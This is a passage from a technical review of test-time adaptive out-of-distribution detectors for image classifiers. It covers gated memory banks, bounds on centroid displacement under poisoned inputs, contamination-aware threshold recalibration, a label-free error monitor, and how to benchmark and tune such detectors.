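The low-contamination rows are too optimistic for shuffled streams. At 1% contamination, WARDEN would almost never store a real OOD input, so its bank would stay nearly empty. WARDEN is much better suited to bursts, because a block of OOD inputs easily supplies the nine that the rule requires.

In the experiments, the bank was much cleaner than the limit requires. Impurity never exceeded 0.111 in 6,960 runs, compared with more than 0.9 for the ungated bank in bursty streams with few OOD inputs. One wrong entry in nine would produce the maximum of 0.111, and nine is the smallest number of entries that WARDEN can admit at once. In another 3,840 runs with new random seeds, six banks ended above 0.111, and all six held fewer than ten entries.

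The limit is loose because it counts every ID input with a small enough p-value, even though admission also requires a group. If the inputs in an all-ID batch are independent, nine of them will practically never all score above the whole reserve. But nine consecutive frames of the same strange-looking car could, and the number of wrong admissions might then come closer to 0.62.

Balachandran also checked for remaining feedback. Over 400,000 admissions to the gated bank, the correlation between impurity and wrong admissions was 0.01. This is weak evidence against feedback because impurity varied little, staying between 0 and 0.111. The stronger argument is that the algorithm never consults the bank when deciding whether to admit an input.

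The limit holds even if someone chooses the OOD inputs, provided that person cannot alter the ID inputs or the reserve. In a test with OOD inputs modified to resemble ID data, the bank stayed clean and false alarms did not increase, but the detector missed almost all of the modified inputs.

### A clean bank that does not improve detection

The reserve must contain no OOD inputs and must match the current ID data. Balachandran ensured the match by taking the reserve from the same test data as the stream's ID inputs. An operator would need 1,500 confirmed ID inputs collected under current conditions, and could also use them to recompute the prototypes directly.

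With an outdated reserve, more ID inputs reach the admission level. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution and have shifted upwards enough to raise a 10% false-alarm rate to 19.4%, the average that Balachandran measured for outdated thresholds. The share of ID inputs beyond the 0.6% level then rises to about 1.8%, or from 0.38 to 1.2 per batch. Heavy fog would be worse, because most cars in a batch might score above every car in a clear-weather reserve, and the gate would admit them all as OOD. Refreshing the reserve with accepted inputs would be unsafe, because the detector would again select the data that determine its later labels.

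WARDEN ranks inputs by their distance to a frozen set of features, so its ranking score never adapts and its AUROC equals that of the frozen detector by construction. If fog makes a car score higher than a deer, WARDEN leaves them in that order.

In WARDEN, the bank can affect only the final decision. WARDEN flags an input if either its frozen score or its similarity to the bank is extreme, and allows each test a 5% false-alarm rate. Balachandran compared WARDEN with versions that used the same streams but ignored the bank. Across 3,840 runs, the median change in the share of OOD inputs detected due to the bank was zero. A version that gave the frozen score the full 10% allowance detected a median of 11 percentage points more of the OOD inputs than WARDEN did, but raised the average false-alarm rate from 5.7% to 9.9%.

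On these features, an operator could leave out the bank and lose almost nothing. Balachandran presents WARDEN as a way to make adaptation safe and does not claim that it improves detection. Other methods have improved detection by using a frozen score to decide which inputs to admit. For example, the detector by Hu, Peng and colleagues admits images by their frozen NegLabel score, and it had about half of NegLabel's FPR95 on the standard ImageNet test. Adaptation may have had less room to improve detection on Balachandran's features, since even adding thousands of correctly labelled ID inputs to the ID bank changed AUROC by less than half a point.

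### Limits on a moving centroid

A detector can also limit the damage to a prototype while continuing to update it. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) studied a detector for web traffic with a single prototype, the average of its recent inputs. It accepts an input within a radius r of this centroid and flags everything else. Each update moves the centroid 1/n of the way to the new input, which is an EMA with momentum 1 − 1/n.

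An accepted input lies within one radius r of the centroid, so it can move the centroid by at most r/n. If every input is chosen to push the centroid in one direction, the total movement grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Kloft and Laskov contrast this with a detector that averages everything it has ever received. Its centroid's movement grows only logarithmically, but it also becomes very slow to follow real changes.

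The limit is much tighter if normal inputs keep arriving. Let ν be the share of harmful inputs and D the centroid's displacement in radii. Harmful inputs push the centroid outwards by at most ν/n per update on average, while normal inputs pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when

D = ν/(1 − ν).

The expected displacement never exceeds 0.053 radii with 5% harmful inputs, or 0.25 radii with 20%, however long the stream runs. A simulation with 5% harmful inputs closely followed the predicted curve.

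This result assumes that the detector always learns from normal inputs, however far the centroid has moved. If it learns only from inputs it accepts, a displaced centroid rejects some of the normal inputs that would have pulled it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that restores a safe earlier state when the detector rejects more than a share α of normal inputs. The limit becomes

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

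For 5% harmful inputs, this is 0.063 radii with α = 1% and 0.17 with α = 10%.

An operator needs to know how many normal inputs the detector rejects to apply the safeguard. An unlabelled stream does not provide this number, but a stored set of confirmed normal inputs could. The centroid could then move while the set used to check it stayed frozen. During a lasting change in the normal inputs, the safeguard would have the same drawback as other resets, because the model is based on normal inputs staying centred on the original centroid.

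### Outdated thresholds and recalibration

A frozen detector needs a threshold set before deployment, usually from training data. In Balachandran's tests, such thresholds produced the 19.4% false-alarm rate, while thresholds set on held-back test data gave the target rate of 10.0%. Shifting the reserve to the new average did not help, because the spread of the features had changed. Correcting both the average and the spread with their true values removed about 75% of the excess false alarms, but using estimates from the stream removed only about 38%.

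Some of the excess may come from calibrating on training images, a simpler cause than changing conditions. A network often fits its training images more closely than new ones, so the training images get unusually low OOD scores. This explanation is plausible for at least the networks trained on CIFAR, because CIFAR's training and test images come from the same collection. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which divides the known data into separate training and calibration sets. Calibrating this way might remove part of the excess without any adaptation.

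Balachandran's remedy, certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), sets the threshold from the stream without deciding which inputs are ID. Suppose a window of 1,000 inputs contains 50 OOD inputs. If the detector flags the 95 highest scores, its false-alarm rate cannot exceed 10%, because even if all 95 were ID, they would make up 95 of the 950 ID inputs. In general, a detector can flag a share

α(1 − π)

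of the stream, where α is the target false-alarm rate and π is the contamination rate.

CDC estimates π from p-values against the old training reserve. About half of the ID inputs should have p-values above 0.5, while OOD inputs should have few. The estimate is

1 − (number of p-values above 0.5)/(half the number of inputs).

If 475 of the 1,000 p-values are above 0.5, the estimate is 1 − 475/500, or 5%. Suppose the ID inputs also look less familiar than before, so that only 400 p-values are above 0.5. The estimate then rises to 20%, and CDC flags at most 80 inputs instead of 95. This error makes CDC miss more OOD inputs but does not cause more false alarms.

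CDC then adds safety margins for random variation in the window. Its formulas imply that, with the paper's confidence setting of 0.05 and a 10% target, CDC cannot flag anything if the window has fewer than about 300 inputs. With 4,000 inputs, the margin on the threshold lowers the share it can flag by about two percentage points.

CDC updates its threshold using a window of recent inputs, but this creates no feedback loop. It includes the frozen score of every input in the window, whether or not the detector flagged it, so a wrong decision does not affect the next threshold.

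Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs with at most 10% contamination, in which the old threshold gave a false-alarm rate of at least 12%. CDC's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. Its median detection rate was 67% of what a threshold set on the true in-distribution scores would achieve. The guarantee assumes independent inputs, but CDC's false-alarm rate also stayed below 10% in all 840 runs with bursty inputs.

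The guarantee can fail if many OOD inputs look familiar, like the foggy deer that landed almost on the bicycle prototype. Their high p-values lower the estimate of π, so CDC may flag too much of the stream. An operator can assume a maximum contamination rate instead of estimating π, but the guarantee then holds only if that assumption is correct. If heavy fog makes nearly every car look more foreign than the typical training car, the estimate approaches 100% and CDC flags nothing. CDC changes only the threshold, so it cannot correct a score that ranks cars above deer.

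### Two streams that look the same

CDC misses some OOD inputs because it cannot distinguish them from inputs of a known class that has changed. Balachandran's two-world theorem shows that no method can always make this distinction without labels or further assumptions, by comparing two situations that produce the same distribution of unlabelled scores.

Take a stream of 10,000 inputs and a threshold that used to flag 10% of ID inputs.

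- In the contaminated world, ID data have not changed. The stream contains 9,500 ID inputs, of which 950 score above the old threshold. It also contains 500 OOD inputs whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the 950.
- In the drifted world, all 10,000 inputs are ID, but their appearance has changed so that 1,450 now score above the old threshold.

The detector receives 1,450 high scores with the same distribution in both worlds, so it must use the same rule in both. To keep the false-alarm rate at 10% in the drifted world, it can flag only 1,000 of these scores, or 69%. In the contaminated world, it therefore catches 69% of the OOD inputs, or 345 of the 500. With labels, an operator could keep the old threshold in the contaminated world and catch all 500 with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

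For a target false-alarm rate α and a contamination rate π, the highest detection rate that a method without labels can guarantee is

α / [π + α(1 − π)].

At a 10% target, this ceiling is 92% when 1% of the stream is OOD, 69% at 5% and 53% at 10%. It applies to methods that also guarantee the false-alarm rate in the drifted world. A method can detect more if it gives up that guarantee or uses a known difference between OOD inputs and unusual ID inputs.

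Balachandran notes that CDC's overall median of 67% is close to the 69% ceiling, but this does not mean CDC is nearly optimal on the benchmarks, because the ceiling applies to OOD inputs that look exactly like unusual ID inputs. Most benchmark images are easier to separate, and at 5% contamination CDC's median was 75%, above the ceiling. Some of the remaining loss comes from CDC's safety margins. A version without one of them retained 71% overall.

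A few labels would usually distinguish the two example worlds. In the contaminated world, 500 of the 1,450 high-scoring inputs are OOD, so if an operator labelled ten at random, the chance that all ten were ID would be about 1.5%.

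## Testing and monitoring a detector that adapts

A benchmark has true labels, so before deployment a developer can check every sample the detector admits for prototype updates and every decision it makes. Many published tests use the labels only to compute an average AUROC on a shuffled stream that is half OOD, and this average can be respectable even if the detector collapses.

### What an average AUROC hides

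Lee and colleagues tested DART on 100 batches, each with 100 ID and 100 OOD images. They computed AUROC and FPR95 within each batch and averaged the results. If a detector's AUROC were 98% for the first 80 batches and then collapsed to 30% for the last 20, its average would be 84%, the same as that of a detector that scored 84% on every batch.

An average over corruptions or datasets can hide failures too. With a small vision transformer, corrupted CIFAR-100 images and five OOD datasets, DART had an average FPR95 of 44% and an average AUROC of 69%. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an FPR95 of 44% usually goes with an AUROC of about 90%. One possible explanation for the gap is a mixture of good and reversed rankings. If 70% of the runs had an AUROC of 96% and an FPR95 of 20%, and the rest were reversed, the average AUROC would be about 68% and the average FPR95 about 44%.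 The mismatch on the same data was smaller with another transformer, Swin-T, which had an FPR95 of 39% and an AUROC of 81%, compared with an expected AUROC of 91%.

Computing AUROC within each batch also hides changes in the scores over time. Suppose one batch has an ID input that scores 1 and an OOD input that scores 3, and the next has an ID input that scores 4 and an OOD input that scores 6. Each batch has an AUROC of 100%. Pooling the four inputs gives 75%, and a threshold fixed at 2.5 flags both inputs in the second batch. Computing FPR95 within each batch does not reveal this either, because the evaluator uses the true labels to set a new threshold for each batch.

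A balanced stream also makes adaptation easier. Every batch contains many OOD inputs, so there are two real groups for a rule that always splits the batch in two to separate.

### Conditions to vary

| Condition | What to test | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination rate | 0%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 90% OOD | ID inputs forced into the OOD store, or OOD inputs dominating the ID prototypes |
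| Arrival order | The same inputs shuffled and in bursts | Wrong admissions between bursts, or correct entries lost before the next burst |
| Batch size | A few inputs up to several hundred | Unstable averages, and splits of batches that contain only one group |
| Speed of shift | An abrupt change and a gradual one | Prototypes that lag, or stop updating because the detector rejects the whole class |
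| First batch | No OOD inputs, or misleading confidence scores | Swapped prototypes and other errors that never fade |
| Return to clean data | The original conditions after a long shift | Prototypes that fit the shift and no longer fit the original data |

Many deployed systems probably receive no OOD inputs in normal use, but tests often leave this case out, perhaps because AUROC is undefined without OOD inputs. Balachandran, for example, tested contamination rates from 1% to 50%. A test with no OOD inputs can still measure the false-alarm rate and how many ID inputs enter the OOD store.

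Batch size affects both how many batches contain OOD inputs and how quickly the prototypes change. In a shuffled stream with 10% OOD inputs, 43% of batches of eight contain no OOD input, compared with fewer than one in a billion batches of 200. If each update keeps 90% of the old prototype, the starting prototype's weight falls to half after about 1,300 inputs with batches of 200, but after only about 53 inputs with batches of eight. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) lists small batches among the known causes of failure in adaptive classifiers.

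Lee and colleagues tested abrupt changes by switching the OOD dataset or the type of corruption during a stream, and DART's AUROC fluctuated only modestly. DART also did well on mixtures of two OOD datasets, with AUROCs of 91% to 95%, but worse on a mixture of all five. The corruption switches they plot go from clean images to Gaussian noise, from noise to snow, and from snow to JPEG compression. They don't plot a return to clean images, which Amar and Lindenbaum did test on their classifiers.

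A developer can test the effect of a poor first batch by running the same stream from several starting states, such as correct, contaminated and swapped prototypes. If the results converge, early errors fade, and the developer can measure how long this takes. If the results remain different, the detector's performance depends on its starting state.

Testing all these combinations takes little computation if the network stays frozen, because the developer can extract every image's features once and replay them in different orders, batch sizes and mixtures. Balachandran used stored features this way, which made thousands of runs practical.

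### Measures to record

Impurity can reveal wrong admissions before they affect the detector's decisions. A memory bank's impurity is a simple count, but a prototype is an average and has no entries to count. For an exponential moving average, a developer can instead track the share of the prototype's weight that comes from wrong inputs. If w is the share of wrong inputs in the latest admitted batch, this impurity r follows the same update as the prototype:

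new r = m × (old r) + (1 − m) × w.

With m = 0.9, a clean prototype that takes in a batch with 30% wrong inputs has an impurity of 3%. Impurity does not measure how far the prototype moved, because a distant wrong input shifts it more than a nearby one. The test labels give the true class average, and the prototype's distance from that average measures the shift.

The false-alarm rate should be measured at the threshold the deployed detector would use, set without the test labels. It should be reported with the share of OOD inputs detected, because a detector that flags nothing has no false alarms. Plotting both over time shows when a failure begins and whether the detector recovers.

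The worst run matters because averages can hide rare but severe failures. In bursty streams with at most 10% contamination, Balachandran's bank of ID features lost a median of 0.2 points of AUROC but a mean of 2.6, so a minority of runs must account for most of the loss. For the bank of OOD features, the median loss was 13 points, and the largest losses exceeded 90, enough to turn a nearly perfect ranking into an almost reversed one.

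Some of the spread between runs is sampling noise, especially when OOD inputs are rare. A stream of 4,000 inputs with 1% contamination contains only 40 OOD inputs, so an AUROC near 90% has a standard error of about two to three points. Tests at low contamination therefore need long streams or many repeats.

Comparing the detector with a frozen copy of itself on the same inputs removes much of this noise, because both versions process the same difficult images. It also shows whether updating helped, which is what matters to an operator. A comparison with other detectors cannot show this, because they also differ in their features and scoring rules.

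### Two studies that seem to disagree

DART's AUROC on corrupted ImageNet images averaged 89.1%, nine points above the next-best detector. Balachandran added thousands of correctly labelled ID inputs to a bank of ID features and found that AUROC changed by less than half a point. The first result suggests that adaptation helps a lot and the second that it barely helps, but the two tests differ in several ways.

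| | DART's main tests | Tests of the ID bank |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Severe corruption of ID and OOD images | Ordinary differences between training and test data |
| Features | Several network layers, compared by plain distance | Stored features, whitened with training data |
| Stored state | One ID and one OOD prototype per layer, built from the stream | Individual ID features, starting from the training set |
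| Labels | The detector's own guesses | True ID labels |
| Stream | Half OOD in every batch | 1% to 50% OOD, shuffled or in bursts |
| Compared with | Other detectors | The same detector, frozen |

The difference in shift is a plausible cause. When appearance changes little, new ID inputs land where the bank already has many training features, so adding them barely changes the distance to the nearest neighbours. Under severe corruption, the ID features move away from the training features, so recent examples could help much more.

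Shift cannot explain all of DART's advantage, because DART also beat the best competing detector by five points on clean ImageNet images. That lead might come from its OOD prototype or from combining several layers. Balachandran's test added only ID inputs, so it did not measure the value of knowing where the OOD inputs lie. Balachandran did find that scoring against a bank of OOD features reduced AUROC even when the bank was clean, but that bank stored individual features instead of the average that DART stores.

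Whitening rescales features so that the training data are uncorrelated and have the same spread in every direction. This could make the frozen detector strong enough that new ID inputs add little, but there is no obvious reason it would make a two-prototype detector fail. On whitened features, scoring inputs by their position between two group averages is close to Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method for separating two groups.

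Stream order cannot explain the half-point result, because true labels prevent wrong admissions in any order. Order may, however, explain why DART avoided the collapse that Balachandran saw in bursty streams, since every batch in DART's test contained 100 OOD images.

The most direct experiment would repeat Balachandran's test on severely corrupted images, keeping the whitening, the bank and the true labels. If AUROC rose by several points, the size of the shift would explain much of the disagreement. If AUROC still barely changed, the next experiment would replace the bank with two prototypes built from true labels, first on whitened features and then on unwhitened ones. This would separate the effect of the stored state from the effect of the features.

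Each version also needs a frozen copy for comparison, because DART's nine-point lead does not show how much its updates contribute. For one corruption, Lee and colleagues plotted the direction between DART's prototypes and found that it moved closer to the direction computed with true labels as more batches arrived, so updating improved the prototypes in that case. Comparing DART with a copy frozen after its first batch would show how much the later updates raised AUROC.

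### A monitor that needs no test labels

After deployment, an operator has no true labels and so cannot compute any of these error measures directly. Schirmer and colleagues developed a monitor for classifiers that adapt during use. It estimates a lower bound on the classifier's error and issues a warning when that bound is too high.

The monitor needs the current model, the unlabelled stream and a labelled calibration set from the original conditions (1,000 images in the main experiments). It flags a prediction as suspect if its uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the highest class probability, exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off is the value that best separates wrong predictions from right ones on the calibration set. The monitor recalculates it with the new model after each update, because adaptation can change the scale of the probabilities.

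The error rate equals the share of suspect predictions, minus suspect predictions that are right, plus unsuspected predictions that are wrong. The operator can measure only the first of these on the stream. The monitor therefore uses

error on the stream ≥ (share suspect on the stream) − (share suspect but right on the calibration set).

Suppose 6% of calibration predictions are suspect but right, and 45% of predictions on the stream are suspect. The lower limit on the stream's error is then 45 − 6 = 39%. If 10% of the stream's predictions are suspect but right and 5% are wrong but not suspect, the true error is 45 − 10 + 5 = 40%, so the limit is correct.

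This works only if the share of suspect but correct predictions on the stream is at most the calibration share plus the stream's share of unsuspected errors. The condition holds in the example because 10% is less than 6% + 5%. If 20% of predictions were suspect but correct, the true error would be 30%, and the lower limit of 39% would be wrong. An operator cannot check this condition without labels from the stream.

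The monitor averages these shares over the whole stream so far and subtracts a margin for random variation. It issues a warning when the result exceeds an upper estimate of the original error plus a tolerance, usually five percentage points. The margins come from a confidence sequence, a set of limits designed to hold at all times simultaneously. If the condition holds and the inputs are independent, the chance of ever issuing a false warning is at most 20% with the settings Schirmer and colleagues used.

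### Tests of the monitor and its delay

Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods on ImageNet, school portraits and satellite images. The monitor gave no warning on unchanged ImageNet images or on the satellite images, where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, it gave a warning within 800 images (25 batches of 32) for every method.

They also made TENT collapse by giving it a high learning rate. TENT soon assigned every image to the same class, and the monitor detected the rise in error shortly afterwards. This is encouraging because the monitor relies on the failing model's own probabilities. Averaging the model's uncertainty worked much worse. When noise gradually increased, it missed the excessive error in three of four cases.

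The reported delays mostly concern problems that begin early in the stream. The monitor tracks the average error since the start, so a long period of good performance delays the detection of a later failure. Suppose a classifier has an error of 20% for 1,000 batches and then gets everything wrong. Even without statistical margins, its average error takes another 67 batches to pass 25%. After 10,000 batches at 20% error, it takes 667. An operator could restart the monitor regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false warning. Schirmer and colleagues suggest accepting more frequent false warnings where late detection would be especially harmful.

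They also report that 100 calibration images work almost as well as 1,000. This is surprising, because their formula adds a margin of 6 percentage points to the original error with 1,000 images and 19 points with 100.

### Applying the monitor to OOD detection

All the test streams contained only known classes. The confidence sequences would also work for errors in ID and OOD decisions, but the rule for finding suspect predictions would have to change.

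A burst of OOD inputs could trigger a false warning even if the detector flagged every one. Suppose that, under the original conditions, 22% of ID predictions are suspect, 6% are suspect but right, and 20% are wrong. If 30% of the stream becomes OOD and all these inputs have low class probabilities, 45% of the stream is suspect and the lower limit on the error is again 39%. The true error is 14% if the flagged OOD inputs count as correct.

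Confident mistakes have the opposite effect. The classifier may label the foggy deer a bicycle with high probability, in which case the monitor does not flag it. Many such errors would raise the number of missed OOD inputs without raising the lower limit.

When a detector updates only its prototypes, the classifier never changes, so recalibration always returns the same cut-off. The monitor's condition failed throughout a stream in only one case, an unadapted classifier under the strongest noise, and Schirmer and colleagues attribute the failure to this fixed cut-off.

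A different measure of uncertainty might help. For T3A and another method that adapts only the final layer, distance to the nearest class prototype gave tighter limits than class probability. In an OOD detector, the monitor could treat inputs near the decision threshold as suspect. But if the prototypes are swapped, most inputs can fall far from the threshold on the wrong side, so the monitor would miss one of the worst failures.

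An operator could also run stored ID images through the current detector and count how many it flags as OOD. This would reveal a swap in clear weather. In fog, the count could also rise when nothing was wrong, because a detector that had adapted correctly might flag clear-weather cars.

A small sample of labels from the current stream avoids this ambiguity for false alarms. About 140 randomly chosen ID inputs are enough to estimate a false-alarm rate near 10% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Measuring missed OOD inputs takes many more labels. At 1% contamination, an operator would have to label about 10,000 random inputs to find 100 that are OOD.

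### Choosing settings without test labels

The momentum, the learning rate and the share of inputs used to update the prototypes can determine whether a detector improves or collapses. A developer who chooses these settings with the test labels uses information that an operator will not have. To measure how much performance a detector loses when its settings are chosen without labels, a study would have to choose each setting twice, once by a label-free rule and once with the true labels, and compare the resulting detectors.

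Balachandran, and Schirmer and colleagues, measured only the effect of a bad setting. When Balachandran raised the share of each batch admitted from 5% to 50%, the OOD bank harmed detection in 99% of runs, up from 61%, and the ID bank in 14%, up from 1%. In the collapse test by Schirmer and colleagues, which used the mildest noise level, TENT's predictions stayed varied with a suitable learning rate. The monitor distinguished the two learning rates, which suggests that it could rule out some harmful settings, but testing two rates on one corruption does not show that it could find the best one.

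Simple label-free criteria can favour the wrong setting. With TENT, choosing the setting with the highest average confidence may select the one that collapses fastest. Choosing the setting that best separates the detector's scores into two groups cannot rule out swapped prototypes, because they separate the scores equally well.

It is safer to choose the settings on simulated streams before deployment. To build these streams, the developer can hold back some known classes to act as OOD inputs, corrupt the images and vary the conditions described above. The frozen detector should be one of the candidates. When the operator cannot detect a collapse, a setting that gains three points on average and never loses more than one is a better choice than a setting that gains five on average but loses 20 in its worst run.

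The final check should use corruptions and OOD classes that were not used to choose the setting. New random seeds are not enough, because they change the order of the inputs but not the kind of shift. Even this check covers only the failures the developer thought to simulate, so the chosen setting may still perform badly in a kind of weather the simulations left out.
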